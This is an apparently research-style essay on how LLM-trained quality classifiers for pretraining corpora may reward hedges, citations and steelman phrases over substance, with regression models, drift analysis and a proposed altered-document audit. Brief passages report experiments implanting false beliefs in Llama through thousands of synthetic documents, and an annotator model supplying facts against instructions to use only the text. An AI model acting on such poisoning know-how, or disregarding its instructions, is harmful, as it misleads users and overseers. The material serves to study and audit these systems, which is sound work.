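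That study had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, with labels stating who had written each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 of 100 pairs when the label credited it to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, but in 44 when the labels were swapped. Date labels had a larger effect, with a gap of 30 pairs between "2025" and "1950". The models' justifications never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

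These labels were in the prompt rather than the answers, so the experiment did not test hedges or citations. The judges also stated their choice before justifying it. Requiring the justification first, as Penedo and colleagues did, might make it more informative, but Marioriyad and colleagues give good reason not to assume that it would.

### Learning markers from accurate labels

A scoring classifier could learn to rely on markers even if it were trained on labels from an annotator model that judged every page perfectly without using them. This is because the classifier can detect markers much more easily than it can assess reasoning.

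A simple regression shows how this happens. Let substance and markers each have a variance of 1, with correlation ρ between them. The annotator's label is the page's true substance. The classifier can count the markers exactly, but gets only a noisy reading of substance, with an error of variance *v*. The weights that best predict the label are:

> weight on the reading of substance = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + *v* − ρ²)
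>
> weight on markers = ρ*v* / (1 + *v* − ρ²)

Here are the weights when the correlation is 0.5.

| Error in reading substance (*v*) | Weight on substance | Weight on markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Substance unreadable | 0 | 0.50 |

A classifier that interprets the text perfectly gives markers no weight. The worse its interpretation, the more it uses markers to predict the annotator's label. Markers improve these predictions, so ignoring them would lower the classifier's score on labels held back from training. Testing it on such labels, as FineWeb-Edu's developers did, therefore wouldn't reveal a problem.

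Bias in the annotator's labels adds to or offsets this effect. If the annotator adds *b* points for each unit of markers, the classifier's weight on markers also rises by *b*. When *v* is 1, an annotator that deducts 0.29 points per unit would produce a classifier with no weight on markers, while one that adds 0.3 would roughly double the weight.

Small classifiers probably have more trouble judging substance. In EMBER, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was far more sensitive to hedges than the 70-billion one, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier has only 110 million parameters. But a classifier with a regression fitted to thousands of scores works differently from a prompted judge, so the trend may not hold for such classifiers, and evidence from actual corpus classifiers is more useful.

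### Pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style

Some of that evidence comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia, all built on the same embedding model.

| Average score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
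|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Rise | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Rewriting moved some documents from a score of 2 or below to a passing score at the usual threshold of 3, which the average doesn't show. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the paper's abstract gives approximately 7% of documents and the main text gives 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that kept a little under 9% of FineWeb's text. The main text also gives more than 7% for the Mixtral version and 5% for the Nemotron version. In a separate test with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

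Some of the increase may be deserved. A rewrite can turn a jumble of sentences into coherent prose, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives a point for coherence. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and noise, so the new version may also contain different information. Rewriting text in Wikipedia's style also changes more than adding a few hedges or references would, and the experiment can't show which changes affected the classifiers' scores.

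It would also help to know whether the annotator model gave higher scores to the rewritten pages. If it did, the classifiers learned the preference from its labels. If not, the preference arose in the classifiers themselves, as in the regression above.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the problem to the labels, which they compared with human ratings. Master's students rated 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students rating each document, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that Llama was generous, but not that it was more generous to pages in Wikipedia's style, since adding 0.77 points to every page would favor no style.

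The choice of documents may also have widened the gap. The researchers started with the documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then picked a sample spread evenly across the annotator's scores. Highly rated pages, which are rare on the web, are common in such a sample. Some of them will have high scores because the annotator overrated them, and a second rater would tend to score those lower. This effect, another case of regressional Goodhart, would produce some gap even if Llama were no more generous than the students on ordinary pages.

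### Where in a page markers count

The 512-token window limits which markers a classifier can use. If the classifier scores only the opening of a page, which is the simplest way to handle a long text, it ignores everything after about the first 400 words. It can then use hedges and in-text citations that appear early, but it misses a limitations section or reference list at the end unless the page is short.

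Steelman formulas have an advantage under this rule. A writer can put "critics raise a serious point" in the second sentence of an essay, then spend 2,000 words stating and answering the point. The classifier's input would include the formula but not the argument, so it would give the same score to an essay that used the formula and never mentioned the critics again.

Substance is also harder to judge from the introduction alone, which increases *v* in the regression. Suppose the annotator model reads the whole essay and scores it highly for how well it answers the critics. The classifier has to predict that score from the introduction. If essays with good answers also tend to have hedges and formulas in their introductions, the classifier will learn to use those to predict the score.

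*Edu-QuRating* divides a page into pieces and averages their scores, so the whole text counts. A 4,000-word essay would have about eleven pieces, and a marker in the introduction would affect only one of them. A reference list would count too, but only in one or two pieces. The classifier still couldn't compare an opening claim with a distant answer to an objection. Averaging would also favour markers spread evenly through a text. In Bakhshi's essays, the models spread their rhetorical devices more evenly than the human experts did.

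### Retraining and classifier drift

A developer who builds a new corpus a year later will have new pages to score and may have a newer annotator model. Either change can alter the results, but they affect the classifier differently.

If the web changes and the developer keeps the old classifier, the filter can get worse, as in the citation example. The classifier's weights and its dependence on markers stay the same, so this isn't classifier drift.

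Retraining on new pages can reduce the classifier's dependence on markers. If the labels are accurate, markers will predict them less well than before, and the classifier will learn to give markers less weight. If dependence increases instead, something else must have changed, most likely the labels. The table shows the two effects in the regression model, with *v* at 1. "Markers spread" means that the correlation between markers and substance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and "biased labels" means that the annotator adds 0.3 for each unit of markers.

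| Classifier | Weight on substance | Weight on markers | Markers relative to substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Retrained after markers spread | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Retrained on biased labels | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| Retrained after both changes | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the spread of markers partly offsets the biased labels, but the classifier still relies more on markers than the original did.

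Newer annotators may not have more of this bias. When GPT-4's correct answers contained hedges, GPT-4-Turbo accepted them 2 points more often, while the later GPT-4o accepted them 19 points less often. A developer who switched from one to the other would have changed how hedges affect the labels without changing the rubric. In Ye and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was also more sensitive than GPT-4-Turbo to fake citations.

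Khurana and colleagues likewise found no sign that more capable models resisted citations better. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 10.2 points for Gemma 4 31B and 3.7 for the smaller, older Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 4 31B still made slightly fewer errors on these prompts overall, 22.7% against 24.1%, because it was much more accurate without citations.

A model may come to associate markers with quality even more strongly if developers train it on a corpus selected by a marker-dependent classifier, or reward it for answers that model judges score highly. Feuer and colleagues found that one model's score from a model judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8 after training on preferences between answers, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. This shows that a model can learn to write in a way that a judge scores highly, but not whether the same model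 would also favour such writing when acting as an annotator.

Drift could happen without a new annotator if the developer saves money by training each classifier on the previous classifier's scores. In the regression model, suppose that each new classifier misreads substance to the same degree as the last one, but makes different mistakes. With the original correlation of 0.5, the weights change like this:

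| Classifier | Weight on substance | Weight on markers |
|---|---|---|
| First, trained on accurate labels | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Second, trained on the first one's scores | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Third, trained on the second one's scores | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Each classifier copies markers perfectly but substance badly, so little of the original judgement is left after three rounds. The weights would stay at their initial values if all three classifiers used the same embedding model and made the same mistakes. Fresh labels from an accurate annotator would also prevent this drift.

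The experiments on judges and classifiers described here all tested fixed models, so they show factors that could contribute to drift but do not measure it over successive rounds. To measure it, a developer would need to keep a sample of old pages and their labels. Relabelling the old pages with the new annotator shows how much the labels have changed, and labelling new pages with the old annotator shows how much the web has changed. The second comparison is possible only while the old annotator is available, which is easier to guarantee with a downloadable model such as Llama than with one a company can withdraw.

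## The loss of blunt but correct writing

A filter can damage a corpus even if publishers never imitate markers and the classifier never drifts, because some sound pages have no markers to begin with. In the invented example of 1,000 pages, the citation filter discarded 40% of the sound ones for this reason. The argument that a model suffers from losing such blunt correct text, meaning accurate and well-founded writing with few or no markers, needs four premises:

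1. Much sound writing carries few markers.
2. A classifier that relies on markers gives such writing lower scores.
3. The remaining text doesn't replace what the filter removed.
4. A model trained on the remaining text learns something worse.

The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the list.

### Writing that needs no hedge

Some genres are blunt for good reason, as four invented examples show.

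A short proof that two odd numbers have an even sum might read, "Take two odd numbers, 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even." A reader can check every step, so a citation would add nothing. A hedge would mislead readers, because "the sum is probably even" implies that there are exceptions.

A repair manual might say, "Disconnect the battery before removing the airbag." If the carmaker wrote the manual, other people cite it as the source. Changing this to "It may be advisable to disconnect the battery" makes the step sound optional, and a mechanic who skips it could set off the airbag.

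A user might write in a bug report, "Version 2.3 crashes when I open any file with a space in its name. If I remove the space, the file opens." A programmer can check this in a minute by repeating the steps. If the user had written that the program "may sometimes crash", the programmer would look for an intermittent fault. A hedge would be right for a guess at the cause, such as "probably the code that reads file paths".

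As a final example, suppose someone on a forum asks whether a 13-amp fuse can replace the 3-amp one in a lamp's plug. An electrician replies, "No. The cable can overheat before a 13-amp fuse blows." A link to the wiring regulations would help a reader who doubts that the writer is an electrician, but it wouldn't make the reason any better. A softer reply, such as "That might not be ideal," could lead the person to fit the 13-amp fuse and start a fire.

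These examples are all about settled or easily checked matters, which is the main weakness of the first premise. Careful writers use more markers on disputed questions, as the experts in Bakhshi's essays did. But even at the experts' rate, more than 70% of sentences have no genuine marker.

A text's score also depends on which markers the filter counts. Proofs are full of "therefore" and "because", which are signs of reasoning under the propella-1 rubric, so a proof could score well while the bug report scored badly. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the web's sound writing is blunt in this sense.

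### What quality filters prefer

The second premise is true by definition for a filter that counts markers, but it has to be tested for a classifier that learns from examples. The available tests cover filters built for other purposes.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied whose writing the GPT-3 filter rated highest. Like Gao, they built their own version of the filter, but their examples of good text included books and Wikipedia as well as pages linked from Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They could match each school to census data on its surroundings, which is rarely possible for web pages.

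Newspapers from larger schools, and from richer, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. The individual effects were modest. In a regression on 968 schools, the average score, which is the classifier's probability that an article is high quality, rose by about one percentage point for each of these:

- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree
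- a 14-point rise in the share of people living in urban areas

All the factors in the regression together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

The style results are more relevant to blunt writing. Among 10,000 opinion articles, with topic held fixed, doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The electrician's answer is very short, and the bug report uses "I". Topic mattered more than either length or pronouns, since articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food.

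The filter also did little to separate reliable news from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). With that many articles, the test would very likely have detected a large difference.

Filters meant to remove harmful text can also remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of real people each one removed. Five of the filters targeted harmful language. One of these, a list of mostly sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people the study classes as post-colonial by origin, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6%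 for men. Under all five harm filters, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of mentions.

The other two were quality filters modelled on GPT-3's, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged.

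Neither study measured hedges, citations or steelman formulas, so they support the second premise only by analogy. In both, selecting text by its wording had effects largely unrelated to the filter's purpose.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the premise. It sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats and examined what two popular filters keep. The filters were FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both increased the share of tutorials, question-and-answer forums and academic writing. Repair instructions, the electrician's reply and many proofs would fall into those formats, so existing filters may well favour several blunt genres.

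That result is reassuring about formats but is weaker evidence about individual pages, since a long, padded tutorial could still displace a short one. A filter for epistemic virtue would also use a different rubric, which might reward hedges directly.

### Whether other pages fill the gap

The web contains a lot of repetition. If a filter drops the electrician's reply, other pages will still explain why fuses have ratings, and some of them will have references. For common knowledge, this is a strong objection to the third premise, but it is much weaker for the bug report, which may be the only page that describes that fault.

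There is some evidence that filtering leaves gaps. Gao's strict filters nearly eliminated text resembling books and medical abstracts. When Wettig and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2% but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%. The filter also raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7. Part of that rise is expected, because filtering deliberately makes the training text less like the rest of the web.

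A higher average benchmark score doesn't show that the losses are minor, because benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what a corpus has lost. *Gaperon* mixed 35 documents containing benchmark questions with ordinary ones and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. It estimated that keeping the top 5% by the DCLM classifier's score would make a model about 20 times as likely to meet a given benchmark sample in a training batch. A filter that favours exam-like text can raise benchmark scores while removing things the benchmarks don't test.

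### Two lessons a model might learn

A model trained on the filtered text might learn to hedge what is certain, or it might learn to treat hedged text as true.

Selection alone could lead a model to hedge settled facts. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages that state settled facts, and 100 of them use a needless hedge. If a filter keeps 90% of the hedged pages and 30% of the blunt ones, 90 hedged and 270 blunt pages remain, and the hedged share rises from 10% to 25%. A model that hedged at the same rate as its training data would then hedge settled facts two and a half times as often as it would have without the filter. If the filter kept only 10% of the blunt pages, the hedged share would be 50%.

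Selection alone would not teach the second lesson. A filter that scores pages only on hedges removes true and false blunt pages at the same rate, so the remaining blunt and hedged pages are as reliable as before. A filter that also rewards substance could teach the opposite. If a page needs three points to pass and a hedge earns one, a hedged page needs only two points for substance, while a blunt page needs three. The blunt pages that pass would then be better on average than the hedged ones.

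To learn the second lesson, a model would have to trust text because of how it is presented. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, proposed that this can happen during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model adopted the claim to the same degree whether the documents attributed it to famous people and institutions, attributed it to invented ones, or omitted such credentials. Replacing technical language with lay language made the model adopt the claim less on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

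In another comparison, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were vague or inconsistent. Revising them to support the claim more clearly and directly made the model adopt it considerably more often, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect. If the same holds for true claims, a corpus that loses its direct statements may teach facts less well, whatever happens to the model's tone. However, the experiment further trained a finished chat model and did not test hedges.

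### Where a model's hedges come from

Developers train a chat model further after pretraining, so a pretraining filter affects how confidently the finished model writes only to the extent that the filter's influence remains after that later training.

Models learn some of their handling of hedges from pretraining. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added "possibly" to factual statements and found that this brought the confidence of Gemma 3 models closer to their accuracy. The effect appeared in the chat versions and also in the base versions, which had only been pretrained. Expressions such as "I'm 0% confident" worked less consistently, possibly because they are rarer in training text.

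Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that on question-answering websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. When Zhou added such phrases to prompts, accuracy was 7% lower with highly confident phrases than with uncertain ones. She attributes this to models imitating how people use these phrases. This is the closest evidence for the second lesson, because a mild hedge made a correct answer more likely. A filter that removed blunt answers would strengthen the pattern, but Zhou did not change any training data, so the link between the dataset and the models' accuracy is a correlation.

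Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, examined pretraining and later training separately. They asked models a question, then the probability that the answer was right. For each case, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the reply. They then used the model's gradients to estimate which documents had more influence on the stated confidence. The table gives their ratios as the share of comparisons in which the document resembling the question and answer had more influence.

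| Model | Pretraining documents | Later training documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43% | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 53% | 63% |

In both stages of training, the larger model therefore depended more on general text about confidence than on text about the subject. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The smaller model depended more on text about the subject, especially in later training, so the pattern does not hold for every model. Their estimates for individual documents are noisy, and they studied numerical probabilities, not hedges.

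Later training can also teach hedging directly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) charts how often epistemic markers appear in instruction datasets. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to fine-tune a model on answers whose hedges match its measured confidence, without changing the content of its claims. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), the fine-tuned models were best calibrated when the expression of uncertainty came after the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned hedges predicted correctness better than stated probabilities on one set of questions, although readers differ widely in how much doubt they think a given hedge expresses.

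A developer could therefore probably correct needless hedging after pretraining, which considerably weakens the fourth premise. The correction wouldn't restore facts that the model never learned because the filter had removed them. It would only teach the model to hedge about them. No published study seems to have compared the expressed confidence of models trained on corpora with different amounts of blunt text, so the size of the pretraining effect is unknown.

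### Keeping blunt pages in

The simplest remedy is a low threshold, such as the minimum of one reason, number or source mentioned earlier. The proof, the bug report and the electrician's answer would all pass. The airbag instruction would fail on its own, but a full page of the manual would almost certainly contain a number and so pass.

A developer could also set separate thresholds by genre and compare manuals only with other manuals. One reason to do so, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, is that FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly over-represents some subjects at the usual thresholds, which becomes a problem if people later use the trained model for a subject the classifier scores low.

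Wettig and colleagues tried a version of this. They used small test runs to decide how much text to take from each topic and format, aiming to do well on two of the nine tasks. Then they applied the quality filter within each group.

| Selection method | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| Chosen mix, random pages within each group | 60.1% | 54.6% |
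| Chosen mix, FineWeb-Edu filter within each group | 62.5% | 56.2% |

HellaSwag was one of the two target tasks, so its improvement is partly by design, but the average rose as well.

Even with separate thresholds, a marker-based filter would rank the wrong manuals higher. Among repair pages, it would still put "it may be advisable to disconnect the battery" above "disconnect the battery". In blunt genres, a developer would do better to ignore the marker score and pick pages at random or by some other test. The third row of the table suggests that this need not hurt performance much, because random pages in a well-chosen mix did slightly better on average than FineWeb-Edu's filter alone.

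Finally, a developer might accept losing some blunt but correct writing in order to remove confident falsehoods. In the 1,000-page example, the citation filter discards 560 unsound pages along with the 120 sound ones, or nearly five for each. That could be worthwhile if real markers separated true pages from false ones as well as citations do in this invented example. The news comparison by Gururangan and colleagues suggests that they may not, although their filter wasn't designed to detect falsehood.

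Whether this loss is worth accepting also depends on how much harm the discarded falsehoods would have done. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, it typically took 2,000 to 10,000 supporting documents to implant a false claim in a model, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile even then. Pretraining may differ, but a blunt error on a handful of pages probably does little damage. Plausible falsehoods repeated across thousands of pages are more dangerous, and their publishers can easily add references.

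## Testing a classifier with altered documents

If a filter keeps a false article with references and discards a blunt repair manual, its developer may suspect that the classifier relies on markers of careful reasoning. Those two pages can't show whether it does, because they also differ in subject, length and genre. An altered-document test compares versions of the same page. An auditor changes only the markers in one version and damages only the substance in another, then checks which change affects the score more.

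### Origins of the method

Software engineers often test a program without looking at its code, by changing the input and checking that the output responds as it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models with a method called CheckList. One kind of CheckList test makes a change that shouldn't change the model's output, such as swapping one place name for another in a complaint to an airline. Another makes a change whose effect should go in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make a model rate it as more positive.

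These tests exposed faults that ordinary accuracy figures did not show. When the researchers added negative phrases to tweets, Google's commercial sentiment model rated 34.6% of them noticeably more positive. A research model that recognized duplicate questions with 91.1% accuracy failed 98% of simple cases in which the two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm.

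In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits that changed the right answer, such as turning the two dogs in a caption into three. Models performed up to 25% worse on these "contrast sets" than on the original test data.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on the original reviews was right about 79.3% of other original reviews, but only 55.7% of the revised ones. It had relied partly on features that tend to accompany a verdict, such as the film's genre, which the workers had no reason to change.

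### Running the audit

The auditor first samples pages from every genre and score band, before seeing how the classifier responds to any edit. With eight genres, five score bands and ten pages from each combination, the sample has 400 pages. It is divided by genre because a hedge that misleads readers of a bug report may be essential in a medical review. Small changes in score alter the filter's decision only near the threshold, so the sample needs pages from the bands there. The auditor then weights each group by its share of the corpus to estimate the effect on the whole.

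Each page needs four versions: sound and blunt, sound and marked, damaged and blunt, and damaged and marked. The original is usually one of the sound versions, and editors write the other three. The damage should range from a wrong number, which a reader needs outside knowledge to notice, to a conclusion that contradicts the sentence before it. A small classifier may miss the wrong number, but that would still be a valid result. Editors should make some of their changes in the first 400 words, because a classifier with a 512-token window may not process the rest.

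A language model that edits a document may also change things it wasn't asked to change, such as sentence rhythm. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each chatbot answer to add the feature under test, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared original web pages with Wikipedia-style rewrites, so part of the rise in score they found could come from rewriting in general.

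Next, each checker reads one version of a page without knowing whether it was edited or how the classifier scored it. The checker judges whether the claims are accurate and well supported, opens any cited source, and scores the page on the classifier's rubric. The auditor then drops edits that changed the substance when they were meant to change only the markers, and edits meant to damage the substance that did no real harm. Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of one of their datasets after similar checks.

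The damaged versions also mustn't be recognizable from their wording alone. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. The features included negation, hedging and length. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, mostly by counting negations. In another benchmark, HaluEval, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

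If editors always damage a page by adding a sentence, the classifier could also detect the damage from the page's length, and the audit would overestimate how well the classifier judges substance. An auditor can look for this problem by training the same sort of simple classifier on the sound and damaged versions, then removing the pairs that help it most. This may remove many of the pairs. Namjoo and colleagues had to drop 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs to bring their classifier close to chance.

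Otherwise the costs are moderate. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check. Revising a film review took about five minutes. At those rates, writing three new versions of 400 pages and having three people check each version would cost $1,320 and take 100 hours of editing. The real cost would be higher because, unlike reversing a film review's verdict, convincingly damaging an argument about concrete requires an engineer.

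### Edits for hedges, citations and steelman formulas

Each family of markers needs its own edits, as these invented examples show.

| Family | Add an empty marker | Keep the marker and damage the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Change "Water expands when it freezes" to "Water may expand when it freezes" | Change "Water expands when it freezes, so frost probably caused these cracks" to "Water probably expands when it freezes, so frost caused these cracks" |
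| Citation | After a correct statement about freezing water, add a reference to a real paper on concrete pigments | Replace a reference to a physics handbook with one to the paper on pigments |
| Steelman formula | Put "Opponents raise a serious point" before the claim that opponents of a 20 mph limit care more about thirty seconds than a child's life | Keep the formula, but replace the opponents' real argument, that the limit slows ambulances, with that caricature |

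The edits in the middle column should never raise a score, and a needless hedge should lower it slightly. The edits in the right-hand column should always lower the score.

The right-hand hedge edit is a particularly strict test because the original and edited sentences contain the same words. A filter that counted hedges would score them equally, even though the edited sentence hedges a fact of physics and presents a diagnosis as certain.

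Real pages usually contain several markers, so the auditor should test each family of markers alone before testing them together. Otherwise the classifier's penalty for hedges could hide its reward for citations.

### Reading the scores

Suppose an audit produces these mean scores for the four versions.

| | Blunt | Marked | Effect of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.6 | 3.3 | +0.7 |
| Damaged | 2.4 | 3.1 | +0.7 |
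| Effect of sound substance | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

Markers add 0.7 points and sound substance adds 0.2, each regardless of whether the other is present. If the filter discards pages that score below 3, it will keep the typical damaged page with markers and discard the typical sound page without them.

Estimating how many decisions the edits change requires the spread of scores as well as the mean, so we assume that each version's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column applies FineWeb-Edu's rounding, which lowers the real cut-off to 2.5.

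| Version | Kept at a cut-off of 3 | Kept at a cut-off of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and blunt | 21% | 58% |
| Sound and marked | 73% | 95% |
| Damaged and blunt | 12% | 42% |
| Damaged and marked | 58% | 88% |

At the higher cut-off, adding markers gets another 51% of the sound pages into the corpus, while damaging the marked pages removes only 15% of them. The lower cut-off admits many blunt pages that the higher one rejects, but it also admits nearly all the damaged pages that have markers.

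With 400 pages, these averages would be fairly precise. If an edit's effect varied between pages with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error would be about 0.04 points for the whole sample and 0.11 for a genre with 50 pages. An effect of 0.2 would therefore be clear overall but rather uncertain for repair manuals alone.

The classifier's score changed three and a half times as much for the added markers as for the damaged substance, but that ratio depends on the size of the edits, since a single wrong number is minor damage and five hedges are a lot of markers. The checkers' scores provide a common scale. If the checkers scored the damaged pages 1.5 points lower on average and ignored the markers, the classifier detected about an eighth of the loss in quality and added 0.7 points for markers the checkers thought worthless.

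The auditor can also use a stricter measure from Gardner and colleagues, who count a model as consistent only if it handles every version of an example correctly. By this measure, a page would pass only if both sound versions scored higher than both damaged ones. The typical page in the example fails because a sound version scores 2.6 and a damaged one scores 3.1.

Repeating the same audit after every retraining would measure classifier drift directly. It might show, for example, that the effect of markers had risen from 0.7 to 0.9 while the effect of substance had stayed at 0.2.

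### Audits of reward models and annotator models

No published audit seems to have applied both kinds of edit to a classifier that selects training text. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed only style, and *Gaperon* planted benchmark questions among ordinary pages without altering them. EMBER and AuthorityBench varied both markers and correctness, but they tested prompted language models.

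Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to a full audit of scoring models. They tested four reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and three language models acting as judges. They altered answers to 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people also chose between the two versions of each answer. The models disagreed with the majority of the three on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting.

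Vagueness is the feature most like an empty marker. The vague answers made many broad claims and few specific ones. The researchers suggest that models learn to favour such answers because they are hard to prove wrong. The experiment did not test hedges or citations separately.

The study reports how often a model prefers the altered version and how often it disagrees with people. An auditor needs both numbers because a model and a group of people could each prefer the flattering answer half the time and still disagree about every pair.

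In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote their own texts to audit annotator models, so they knew the correct labels. Each text described an ordinary person, named after one of 995 public figures in some versions and given an unknown name in others. When a text stated an occupation that conflicted with the public figure's, none of the three models used the public figure's. When a text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's in 17% of cases, despite instructions to use only the text. The other two models never did this.

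GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country were true of the public figure 98.6% of the time, so checking them against the facts would have flagged few of them. An annotator model scoring reasoning could make a similar mistake by giving a page credit for evidence that it learned in training but that isn't on the page. Editors should therefore delete the evidence from some pages instead of changing it.

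The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Warning GPT-5.6 Luna that experts would check its labels and remove inaccurate annotators raised the rate of remembered occupations by 8.7 points. A developer who adds stern demands for accuracy to an epistemic rubric should test the new version as carefully as the old one.

### Training on altered pages

If a classifier fails the audit, the most direct repair is to add altered pages to its training data, labeled according to their substance. This worked well for Kaushik and colleagues, who trained a classifier on both original and revised film reviews. It correctly classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues had more modest success with reward models. Training on pairs that marked the altered answer as worse reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with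 little effect on their general benchmark scores.

The repair may work only for the kinds of edit in the training data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary examples, training on examples that editors had altered by inserting words raised accuracy from 75% to 79% on other insertions. But it lowered accuracy from 69% to 55% on examples altered by adding or removing a negation, a drop that an audit testing only insertions would have missed.

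Joshi and He explain this with a simplified mathematical model. If editors change only some of the features that determine the answer, a classifier trained on the edits learns to ignore the rest. They prove that training on such incomplete edits can be worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal. Similarly, a classifier trained on documents altered to include wrong numbers and needless hedges might learn to detect those and give less weight to whether an argument is coherent.

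Using more varied edits helps, but it takes more work and may not be enough for a small classifier. A model that can't already judge whether a reference supports a claim won't learn to do so from a few thousand pairs, however good the labels are.

### Masking the markers

A developer could instead hide the markers from the classifier. Wang and Song replaced every name with a placeholder, which eliminated the unsupported occupations, ages and countries. It also raised the accuracy of gender labels to 100% in texts where pronouns gave the answer. A one-sentence reminder that the person might just share a famous name also eliminated these unsupported details, but it made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious, lowering its accuracy on those gender labels from 85.9% to 77.7%.

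Names are easier to mask than markers of careful reasoning. Deleting "may" from "the drug may cause liver damage" turns a careful claim into a false one. Replacing each reference with a placeholder doesn't help if the classifier learns to count placeholders, so the developer would have to remove the references altogether. A list of stock phrases that introduce a steelman will always miss some rewordings.

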